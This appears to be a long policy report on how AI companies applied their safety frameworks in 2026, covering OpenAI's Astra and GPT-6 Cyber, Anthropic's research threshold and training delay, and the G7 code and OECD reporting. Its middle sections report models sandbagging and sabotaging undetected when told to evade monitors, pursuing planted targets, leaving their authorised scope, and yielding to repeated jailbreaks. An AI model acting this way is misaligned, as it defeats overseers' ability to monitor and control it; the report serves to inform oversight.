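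It is unclear whether the framework required this pause. Version 2 requires safeguards during development for a Critical model, and OpenAI's default was to halt development until it had specified them. On a narrow reading, a suspicion that Astra was Critical did not trigger the rule, so OpenAI did more than it had promised. But OpenAI had treated earlier models as High because it could not rule that level out. If the same practice applied to Critical, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were those safeguards, but then it wrote the standard and judged its own compliance within the same few weeks.

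OpenAI also slowed down because of the Hugging Face breach in July. It stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some for Astra, and held back larger training runs for longer. Infosecurity Magazine reported that on 18 August work on Astra was still paused, pending a move to systems that met the new requirements. OpenAI restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. Because the two pauses overlapped, outsiders cannot tell how long the capability finding alone would have delayed Astra.

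On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have encountered those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and found and used two previously unreported flaws.

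The expert-led tests came closer to a real attack. Astra broke out of a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and could then run commands on the computer itself. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI named neither product, which is sensible while attackers could still exploit the flaws but makes the claims harder to check. One version of the Critical threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and the public evidence describes only a few, so OpenAI seems to have resolved any remaining doubt cautiously.

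### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI had to guard against two dangers: an attacker could misuse Astra, or Astra could attack something without anyone asking it to.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, to reduce misuse. In jailbreak tests seeking harmful cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly, and one who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent (1 − 0.915²⁰). OpenAI therefore added other safeguards, including automated filters and stricter refusals for accounts it considered risky.

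To test the second danger, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about the kind of behaviour OpenAI had seen in July, but weaker evidence about misbehaviour it has not yet seen, because the company designed the test around a known failure.

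OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced its doubts. It judged that the safeguards met its framework's standard, which is that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It withheld the most advanced cyber functions from ordinary users and gave them first to a small group of testers. Access would later widen through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

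OpenAI warned that the safeguards could also mistakenly interrupt harmless tasks, even some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). ChatGPT users might be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI told it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it had given the model that instruction.

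In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better in tests of its actions. But a model that reveals less in its reasoning might also draw fewer flags without behaving any better.

OpenAI kept updating Astra's system card after the release. On 22 September it added results from updated alignment tests, and a week later it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who relied on the original card would have missed this new use of a Critical model, which is significant because running all the time gives the model more chances to make mistakes.

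### GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find security flaws and work out how attackers could exploit them. OpenAI rated the model Critical. At first, only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised work such as simulated attacks, could use it. OpenAI planned to extend access to all the programme's approved customers within weeks.

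The results that CNA reported show why the company restricted it:

- OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, rated as high severity.
- The model helped to produce working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown.
- OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux flaws to the people who maintain the software and proposed fixes.

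Refusals are of limited use as a safeguard for a model like this, because an authorised tester needs the same help as an attacker. OpenAI therefore has to rely much more on choosing its users well. That safeguard also depends on customers' security, because an honest customer's account can be stolen.

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI held the model back because of its behaviour, without needing to find a new dangerous capability.

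A capability threshold can also lead a company to demand better behaviour from every later model that is at least as capable. For a model with Astra's cyber abilities, OpenAI's safety standard includes protection against unauthorised actions by the model. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, a poor alignment result would therefore also have weakened the case that its safeguards were adequate.

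### Mythos Preview and a safeguard that customers disliked

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners before making Mythos-class models generally available in June 2026. Its concerns about these models included cyberattacks, which none of the four thresholds in its policy covers. In June, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days so that it could detect new kinds of attack. Many business customers expect AI companies to keep none of their data. Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that OpenAI continued to let eligible customers of its most advanced models choose to have none of their data kept.

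The retention rule may have resulted partly from the internal report on data retention that Anthropic completed by April under its Frontier Safety Roadmap. If so, a goal that Anthropic never treated as a hard commitment led to a safeguard that had drawbacks for the company.

In November, Anthropic changed the arrangement after customers complained. Businesses can now store the data on their own cloud services and hold the encryption keys, while Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds something suspicious, both the customer and Anthropic receive an alert, but only the customer can read the data and decide how to respond. This should work well when a criminal has broken into an honest company's account, but it offers much less protection when the customer is the attacker, because Anthropic would be alerted without being able to see what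 was wrong.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic had made its own statement eight days earlier, in the filing that disclosed its finding on automated AI research.

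Zinner found that Anthropic had revised the same passage twice in about two weeks. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November, it had met the threshold. It was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports.

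Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of one of the most important findings under the policy from a filing written for investors. One advantage of such a filing over a blog post is that investors can sue a company that misleads them in it.

Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. Most of the measures its policy sets out for this point closely resemble goals already on its Roadmap, including security research, better testing for jailbreaks and searchable records of AI development, though the finding may have made this work more urgent. The records address the danger, described in the filing, that Anthropic could "lose visibility" over parts of its work as AI does more of it. The policy also calls for systematic checks of the models' alignment, including study of their internal workings and attempts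 to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic's founders told investors in a letter that safe development might require a slower pace, especially when AI systems themselves are driving progress, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Critics doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improving AI was its competitive advantage, Techkoll reported.

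### The delay to January 2027

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Amodei said the company could delay further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

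The announcement came 20 days after the filing, but Amodei did not present the delay as a policy requirement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called Anthropic's actions "voluntary and unilateral" and described them as first steps towards rules he wants legislators to adopt. He also said no safety incident had prompted the delay, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

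Starting six weeks later need not delay progress by six weeks, since researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. But Anthropic had also shifted dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from teams that train and run its models, and was now moving more than 100 others. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

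Anthropic plans to experiment with a 14-day wait after it trains each model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable, but it can use the model for safety and security work after clearing it for internal use. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With three such models a year, Anthropic's waits would total 42 days, and the waits he proposes would total 180 to 270. Researchers could use the previous model during a wait, so they would lose only the extra speed that the new one would provide.

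Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reported that the company postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Whether this counts as a pause depends on where Anthropic draws the line between a new frontier model and an update.

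thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic's broader strategy of raising standards while leading the field also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI, and that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate". The delay partly answers the first criticism, because it gives rivals time to catch up. It doesn't answer the second, because a company can delay training and still lack adequate safeguards when it starts.

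### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have disclosed similar decisions that are less clearly connected to their frameworks. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Companies limit early access for many reasons, including limited computing power, so the restriction alone does not show that the model reached one of Google's Critical Capability Levels.

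Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The delay is some evidence that a company can hold back a model without an industry-wide agreement. It would be better evidence for Meta's framework if the company tied the delay to one of the catastrophic outcomes the framework lists.

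### Which actions did the frameworks require?

The table separates what the frameworks asked for in the main cases of 2026 from what the companies added.

| Decision | What the framework required | What the company added | What outsiders could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause on Astra | Safeguards during development if Astra was Critical, with no clear rule for a suspicion | Early public warning, and arguably the pause itself | Whether all the work that continued met the new controls |
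| Astra's release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Detailed disclosure that the model was harder to monitor | How the safeguards would perform against new kinds of attack |
| GPT-6 Cyber's release | The same standard | Reports of flaws to software maintainers | How carefully OpenAI vets customers |
| Anthropic's research finding | Security, alignment and record-keeping plans, with progress in Risk Reports | A six-week training delay and a 14-day wait, though Anthropic did not tie either to the finding | The forecasts behind the finding |

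The frameworks had a clearer effect on safeguards than on timing. OpenAI's framework gave it a reason to strengthen its controls before it released Astra, and Anthropic's level 3 led it to add safeguards to Opus 4. But the companies could have avoided several of the longest or most costly delays, including those of Mythos and Anthropic's next training run, without breaking a clear promise. They deserve credit for those delays, but because the delays were optional, nobody can count on the companies to do the same next time, when a rival may be closer or investors less patient.

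The delays have also been short. Techkoll reports that OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, about seven weeks after news emerged that it had shelved GPT-6.1. A few weeks can be enough to repair a particular safeguard. Anthropic's research threshold is a harder test because the danger it describes grows with each new generation of models, and a single repair will not remove it.

The findings are the hardest part for outsiders to check. In August, Anthropic reported that its leading indicators showed progress accelerating "by less than a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of the report and calculated from Anthropic's figures that the factor was 1.97, according to Zinner. Both statements are accurate, but readers of only the public one could not have known how close the factor was to 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking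 the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The November finding is even harder to check, because it rests partly on expectations, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

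## What does the G7 code ask for, and how much of it do the frameworks cover?

The G7 code covers many more subjects than the company frameworks do. Developers who follow it should address biased outputs, privacy and copyright as well as weapons and cyberattacks. But the code sets no level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model.

### How the code came about

The Group of Seven (G7) consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, and the EU also takes part. Its members launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their May 2023 summit in Japan in response to the rapid spread of generative AI, according to Brookings' *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.

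The G7 published the code on 30 October 2023, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. The UK government had issued its list of emerging safety processes three days earlier. In December, G7 ministers adopted a wider package that included the code, a set of principles for everyone who works with AI, and plans for joint projects. The G7 leaders then endorsed the package.

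The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is "voluntary guidance", with no regulator and no penalties. Companies, universities and public bodies may endorse it, and each country may apply it in its own way. The G7 wanted organisations to follow the code while governments worked on more lasting and detailed rules.

The verbs in the code also vary in strength. Organisations "should" publish reports, but the G7 only "encourages" them to label AI-generated content. In a few places, organisations "commit" to something, which sounds firmer, but the G7 sometimes qualifies the commitment. For example, organisations "commit to devote attention" to a list of risks "as appropriate", so a company could meet that commitment by considering a risk and deciding to do nothing about it.

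### The eleven actions

The code calls on developers to do eleven things:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using both internal and independent external tests.
2. Look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after release, and deal with them.
3. Publish reports on the capabilities, limits and suitable uses of every significant new system.
4. Share information about risks and incidents with other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
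5. Write, follow and disclose policies on governance and risk management, including privacy policies.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Give users ways to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Prioritise research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
9. Prioritise AI systems that help with the world's greatest challenges, such as climate change, health and education.
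10. Help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Action 1 includes a list of risks that developers should consider when they design tests. The list starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, followed by offensive cyber capabilities. Most company frameworks also cover both. The next entries are dangers to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The remaining entries are bias and breaches of the law, threats to democratic values such as disinformation, and chain reactions that could affect "an entire city".

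### Eleven actions against the frameworks

The table compares each action with what a typical safety framework contains. "Covered" means the frameworks address the main request, at least for severe risks.

| Action | Coverage | Example from a framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find and reduce risks | Partly covered | OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, but tracks only three categories of risk |
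| 2. Monitor after release | Covered | OpenAI can rely on usage monitoring if it would catch a malicious user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale |
| 3. Report publicly | Partly covered | Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, but on catastrophic risks rather than on a model's general limits and suitable uses |
| 4. Share information | Partly covered | Anthropic plans to advise policymakers if a model crosses its threshold for novel weapons |
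| 5. Have governance policies | Covered | Anthropic puts a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying out its policy |
| 6. Invest in security | Covered | Google recommends "Security level 2+" for models that reach its critical levels for misuse |
| 7. Mark AI-generated content | Absent | Google's five critical levels concern weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research |
| 8. Prioritise safety research | Partly covered | Anthropic's Roadmap includes "moonshot" projects on security, but its goals do not extend to research on bias or privacy |
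| 9. Work on global challenges | Absent | Anthropic weighs a model's benefits against its risks, which is not a promise to pursue any particular benefit |
| 10. Support technical standards | Partly covered | Google uses RAND's security scale, a shared yardstick but not an international standard |
| 11. Protect data and intellectual property | Absent | Anthropic's first policy left bias and privacy to separate work |

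By this count, the frameworks cover three actions, partly cover five and leave out three. A stricter reader could mark action 5 as partly covered, because the frameworks don't include privacy policies, and action 10 as absent, because a company can borrow a scale from a research organisation without helping to write standards.

The frameworks match the G7 code most closely on security, since nearly all those METR compared include measures to protect model weights. But the code calls for security suited to the risks of any advanced system, while the frameworks mostly specify stronger protection once a model reaches a threshold.

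The frameworks also cover the severe risks on the G7's list unevenly. OpenAI puts nuclear and radiological dangers and self-replicating models in its Research Categories, for which it has not yet set thresholds. Google's manipulation level could apply to an extreme form of disinformation, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025.

### What the frameworks leave to other policies

A subject that is missing from a company's framework may still appear in its other policies. Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes the company's Frontier Safety Framework as a complement to its existing practices. Google uses SynthID to put invisible watermarks in AI-generated images, audio, text and video, and it lets websites opt out of having their content used for AI training.

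OpenAI has similar policies outside its Preparedness Framework. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company attaches signed data to images from several of its tools so that people can check where the images came from. It also filters websites that host pirated material out of its training data, trains its models to refuse requests to recite copyrighted works, and tests for bias.

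There is a reasonable case for keeping these subjects separate, because a company can often measure and correct bias after release but cannot undo a pandemic. A framework that treated a biased answer and a biological weapon the same way might also give executives a reason to treat every threshold as negotiable.

A drawback of this separation is that companies rarely say how much bias or how many privacy failures would stop a release, whereas the frameworks at least describe the capabilities that trigger safeguards. OpenAI reports that it assesses risks, including those to privacy and fairness, by likelihood and impact against "defined risk thresholds". Risks above its tolerance require redesign, escalation or avoidance. This system sounds more complete than OpenAI's framework because it limits risk as well as capability, but the report doesn't give the thresholds, so a reader can't tell whether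 any model has ever exceeded one.

### Does the code contain a threshold or a duty to stop?

The code contains no capability threshold and no numerical limit on risk. Under action 1, developers should make sure that their systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the G7 does not define "unreasonable". Under action 3, they should publish the results of tests that assess whether a system is fit to move "beyond the development stage". This implies that some systems should fail, but the G7 sets no pass mark and doesn't specify what a developer must do after a failure.

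The G7 code's closest equivalent to a duty to stop appears before its eleven actions. Under it, organisations "should not develop or deploy" advanced AI in ways that help terrorists or criminals, weaken democracy, do particular harm to a person or community, or create "substantial risks" to safety, security or human rights.

This passage is broader than any company's framework. It could cover a system that seriously harmed a small community, even if the system caused far fewer than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's first definition of a catastrophe. It also applies to both development and release. But it sets no procedure, so nobody has to test for a "substantial" risk, decide by a certain date whether one exists, or pause while finding out.

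Suppose a developer finds that its new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Under OpenAI's framework, the model would be rated High, and the developer could not release it until staff had shown that the safeguards were good enough. Under the G7 code, the developer should take "appropriate" measures, secure the model and publish its test results. It could release the model with a weak filter, describe the filter honestly, and still claim to have followed all eleven actions. A critic could cite the code's passage on substantial risks, but the developer could answer that the filter had made the risk insubstantial.

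The code also does not cover several questions that take up much of the frameworks: what a company should do when a rival releases a dangerous model, who inside the company should have the final say on a release, and when staff may start to use a new model. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 added the missing thresholds and a promise to stop, though each company still sets its own limits.

A company's framework is a better guide than the G7 code to when the company might stop, but it may still leave a lot to the company's discretion. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the updated frameworks of leading companies "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear decision authority.

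### How the G7 reporting scheme works

In the code, the G7 promised to develop tools for monitoring whether organisations carry out the actions. It gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that compares policies and collects data across countries. G7 members asked for a monitoring scheme in March 2024, and the OECD tested a draft from July to September, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

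Companies helped to design the scheme. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as members of the task force, along with research bodies and SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management. Their involvement probably made the questions easier for developers to answer, but it also let the companies help decide what the public would ask them.

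The OECD launched the scheme on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* recorded that thirteen companies had promised to take part and that the first deadline was 15 April. Twelve of them had published reports by 23 April. Amazon published its report on 31 October.

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven parts:

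- identifying and evaluating risk (8 questions)
- managing risk and securing information (8)
- public reporting on AI systems (5)
- governance and incidents (8)
- marking AI-generated content (2)
- research on safety and social risks (4)
- benefits to people and the world (4)

Most questions are open-ended, and some contain several smaller ones. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates that completing the framework takes three to four hours, depending on how easily staff can find the information.

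None of the 39 questions is about which capability would lead a company to withhold a model. The closest is the first, on how an organisation defines types of risk "such as unreasonable risks". Another is about how it tests whether a system is ready to move beyond development. A company can describe detailed thresholds in its answers, but it can also complete the questionnaire without having any.

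### Why sources give 19, 20 and 25 reports

Accounts of the scheme's first year give different totals because they count at different times. The number 20 also has two meanings.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 20 organisations | Participants in the 2024 test of the draft, from ten countries |
| 19 reports | Reports published under the finished scheme by 23 April 2025 |
| 20 reports | Those 19 and one from TELUS Digital on 28 May, which the OECD analysed in September |
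| 25 reports | All reports published in 2025, including five between October and December |

The dates come from the OECD's list of reports. The OECD is partly responsible for the confusion. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page states that the first round produced 25 reports and that the OECD analysed them in its 2025 study. But the abstract of that study, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, gives the number as 20. The other five reports came out after the study.

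### What the OECD found about large and small developers

The 20 organisations ranged from OpenAI and Microsoft to a Korean preparatory school. The OECD (2025) reported in September that many of them were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. These included adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and AI tools that help examine other AI systems.

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* presents early findings from the first 19 reports. Larger companies often focused on risks across society, such as bias or large-scale misuse, while smaller ones emphasised problems in their own sector. A few major technology companies led in watermarks and similar tools for marking AI-generated content.

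How open companies were had more to do with who their customers were. Those that sell to consumers often published detailed reports on their models, while those that sell to other businesses often gave such information to clients privately.

These findings describe what organisations chose to report about themselves. The sample is small and self-selected, and probably leaves out careless developers, who have little reason to volunteer. The findings are therefore a useful catalogue of practices but a poor basis for estimating how common those practices are. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* that the reports varied widely, partly because the questionnaire had little structure. Some apparent differences between companies may only reflect how their staff read the questions.

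### What three companies wrote about thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their first reports within four days in April 2025. Each had a safety framework in force, so readers can compare each company's report with its framework.

OpenAI gave the clearest account of its limits. It stated the rules for High and Critical models much as they appear in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which it published the same month. But it also wrote that it rated "post-mitigation risk in a scorecard", its first framework's method, which version 2 replaced. The report therefore mixed old rules with new ones, perhaps because staff wrote the answers while the framework was changing.

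On release decisions, OpenAI said that a group of senior leaders reviews safety evaluations and makes recommendations to management, with oversight from a board committee. This also matches its framework. It added that a Deployment Safety Board, set up with Microsoft, reviews launches "in certain circumstances", which it did not specify. OpenAI was not asked about its rival clause, which can lower the safeguards it requires, and did not mention it. The clause is important for anyone judging how firm the High threshold is.

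Google explained the structure of its framework but did not describe the abilities that would put a model at any of the framework's levels. It described thresholds for misuse and for "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. It also described early warning tests, with an alert threshold that flags when a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

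Google's G7 report is also vaguer about release than its framework. Under the February 2025 framework, a model at a critical misuse level could go into general release only if a governance body approved its safety case. In the G7 report, Google wrote that the decisions of its Responsibility and Safety Council "inform releases", which need not mean that they can block one. The report covers all of Google's models, most of which are not at a critical level, so the looser wording may be accurate for ordinary launches, but it leaves out the strictest rule.

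Anthropic's answers contain the least information. In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), more than 30 of the 39 answers only refer readers to other pages, mainly the Transparency Hub on its website. The report does not state any threshold or explain how Anthropic decides whether to release a model, although Anthropic's policy at the time covered both in detail.

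| Company | Thresholds in its April 2025 report | Release decisions in its report | Compared with its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rules for High and Critical models | Senior leaders advise management, with board oversight | Mostly the same, with traces of the first version and no mention of the rival clause |
| Google | The kinds of critical level, and alert thresholds | Council decisions "inform releases" | Less specific about capabilities and less strict about release |
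| Anthropic | None in the text | None in the text | Readers have to look up the policy itself |

Referring readers to another page avoids repetition and can give them more detail than a short answer would, but the company can change that page after submitting its report. Many of the answers in Anthropic's April 2025 report refer readers to its *Voluntary Commitments* page. By 2026, that page described the framework Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026, so anyone following the reference would find text written well after the report. The scheme is meant to let readers follow an organisation from year to year, which is hard if the old answers change.

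### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026, after a trial with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) lists four main changes:

- The questionnaire is simpler and more structured, mainly to help small and medium-sized businesses.
- It distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI systems, so that each can focus on the questions most relevant to its role.
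- Organisations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue and add new ones.
- It takes account of newer technology, including AI agents.

The more structured form should help with the variation that Hersey described. Separate questions for different roles should also make comparisons fairer, because a railway company that uses a chatbot has no model weights to protect. But none of these changes concerns thresholds or release decisions, although *From black box AI to operational AI transparency*, an opinion post on the OECD's site, had suggested that the scheme reflect progress on safety thresholds.

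More than 50 organisations promised to use the new version, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral AI. By 30 November 2026, the OECD had listed 35 reports for the year, 31 of them dated 2 October. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere had reported, and apparently Google had too. Amazon and Mistral AI had not yet published new reports. Neither Meta, which had helped to design the scheme, nor xAI appeared on the list in either year.

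The new version has attracted a wider range of organisations, as the OECD intended. Ten of the 35 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, up from none in the first round. The French organisations include the Paris transport operator RATP and the freelance marketplace Malt. Wider participation helps spread good practice, but it does little to improve oversight of the most dangerous models, which only a handful of companies build.

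Reports from the leading developers have also been infrequent. Under the first version's rules, organisations had to report at least every 12 months, but about 17 months passed between the first and second reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. The redesign explains some of the gap, and the OECD may have held finished reports to publish them together. In the meantime, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI began to rewrite its framework.

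### Does an unverified report test anything?

The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on the first version, staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they "will not assess or verify the substance". A place on the OECD's list does not certify that an organisation follows the code.

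The OECD defends the scheme mainly as a way to spread knowledge. Jerry Sheehan, its director for science, technology and innovation, argued in an OECD (2025) statement that voluntary reporting gives organisations common reference points, which can spread good practices and "reduce regulatory fragmentation". He also expected greater transparency to build trust in AI and speed up its adoption.

Participants also told the OECD that the work helped them coordinate teams, compare themselves with others and clarify who was responsible for what. This is plausible, especially for a small company that has never had to write down how it handles incidents. The feedback is weaker evidence of a benefit to OpenAI or Google, which already had large safety teams and published frameworks. It also comes only from organisations that chose to take part.

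Reporting can bring these benefits without anyone checking the answers, but readers need that checking to trust the reports. If a careful company and a careless one can submit equally reassuring reports, readers have no reason to trust either of them more. Checking can take much longer than reporting. A company can fill in the questionnaire in an afternoon, while METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks on a single question about Anthropic and were still uncertain at the end.

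Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The scheme's one possible sanction is removal from the OECD's list, which the first version's rules allowed if an organisation's actions did not match its report. The OECD does not look for such mismatches itself, so it has to rely on journalists, researchers or employees to find them.

A published answer at least gives those people something to check. On 18 April 2025, Google reported that it "regularly" published technical reports and model cards, its equivalent of system cards. Nine days earlier, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) had reported that Google released one of its most advanced models without a card, apparently breaking promises it made at Seoul and elsewhere. Google's answer may not have been false, because "regularly" is vague, but nobody could have learned from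 it that a card was missing. A question about the dates of each major release and its model card would have revealed the delay.

How much outsiders can check therefore depends on how specific the answers are. OpenAI committed in its report to a rule about High and Critical models, which readers can compare with what the company later did with Astra. Anthropic's report contained no such rule, so the company did not contradict the report when, ten months later, it gave up its pledge to pause.

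## How do the frameworks score when tested against government guidance and risk-management standards?

The G7 code does not specify a level of danger at which a developer must stop, so comparing a framework with it reveals little about the company's thresholds. To assess those thresholds, researchers have compared the frameworks with more detailed standards, namely a UK government list of practices, the EU code, and risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

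### Turning guidance into a test

Assessors split a standard into criteria, look for a clause in the framework that matches each one, and judge how fully the clause meets it.

One practice on the UK list, for example, is to inform the authorities when a model meets a risk threshold. In its first policy, Anthropic mentioned consulting governments only about loosening its own restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened a global catastrophe. An assessor would probably mark that as a failure. By version 2.2, in May 2025, Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than level 2 protection. That would pass, although a strict assessor might mark it down because the promise covers only one country's government.

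A framework's score measures what a company has promised, but not whether it keeps its word. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives the example of xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. A score can also understate a company's safety practices, because the company may do more than it writes down. And a company can get credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

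### The UK list of October 2023

Under "responsible capability scaling", the UK government listed seven groups of practices:

1. Assess risks before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring them.
2. Set risk thresholds in advance.
3. Commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, then assess the residual risk.
4. Adapt the safeguards to each stage of development and deployment.
5. Prepare to pause if a model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready.
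6. Share details of risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other AI companies.
7. Set up internal accountability and outside verification.

The government's most demanding recommendation was that companies define thresholds so specifically that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. A limit on a test score would satisfy this, but "meaningful" help to a novice probably would not, because two biologists could disagree about the same results. The government conceded that no set of tests would reliably detect every risk, and suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and unexpected observations. It also recommended leaving a buffer below each threshold.

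Companies should also tell the authorities when a model meets a threshold, and again before they deploy it. The board might approve the scaling policy, and named individuals might be accountable for key decisions. Companies should try small or reversible releases before large or irreversible ones.

Because the list was only a point of reference, a company with a low score has not broken any rule.

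MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, criticised the government's list of requests in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). It found most of the requests reasonable but said that some things, such as independent risk assessments, were "glaringly missing". This criticism is only partly fair, because the government did suggest outside testing of models and independent audits, though it left the overall judgement of risk to the company.

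### The first scores

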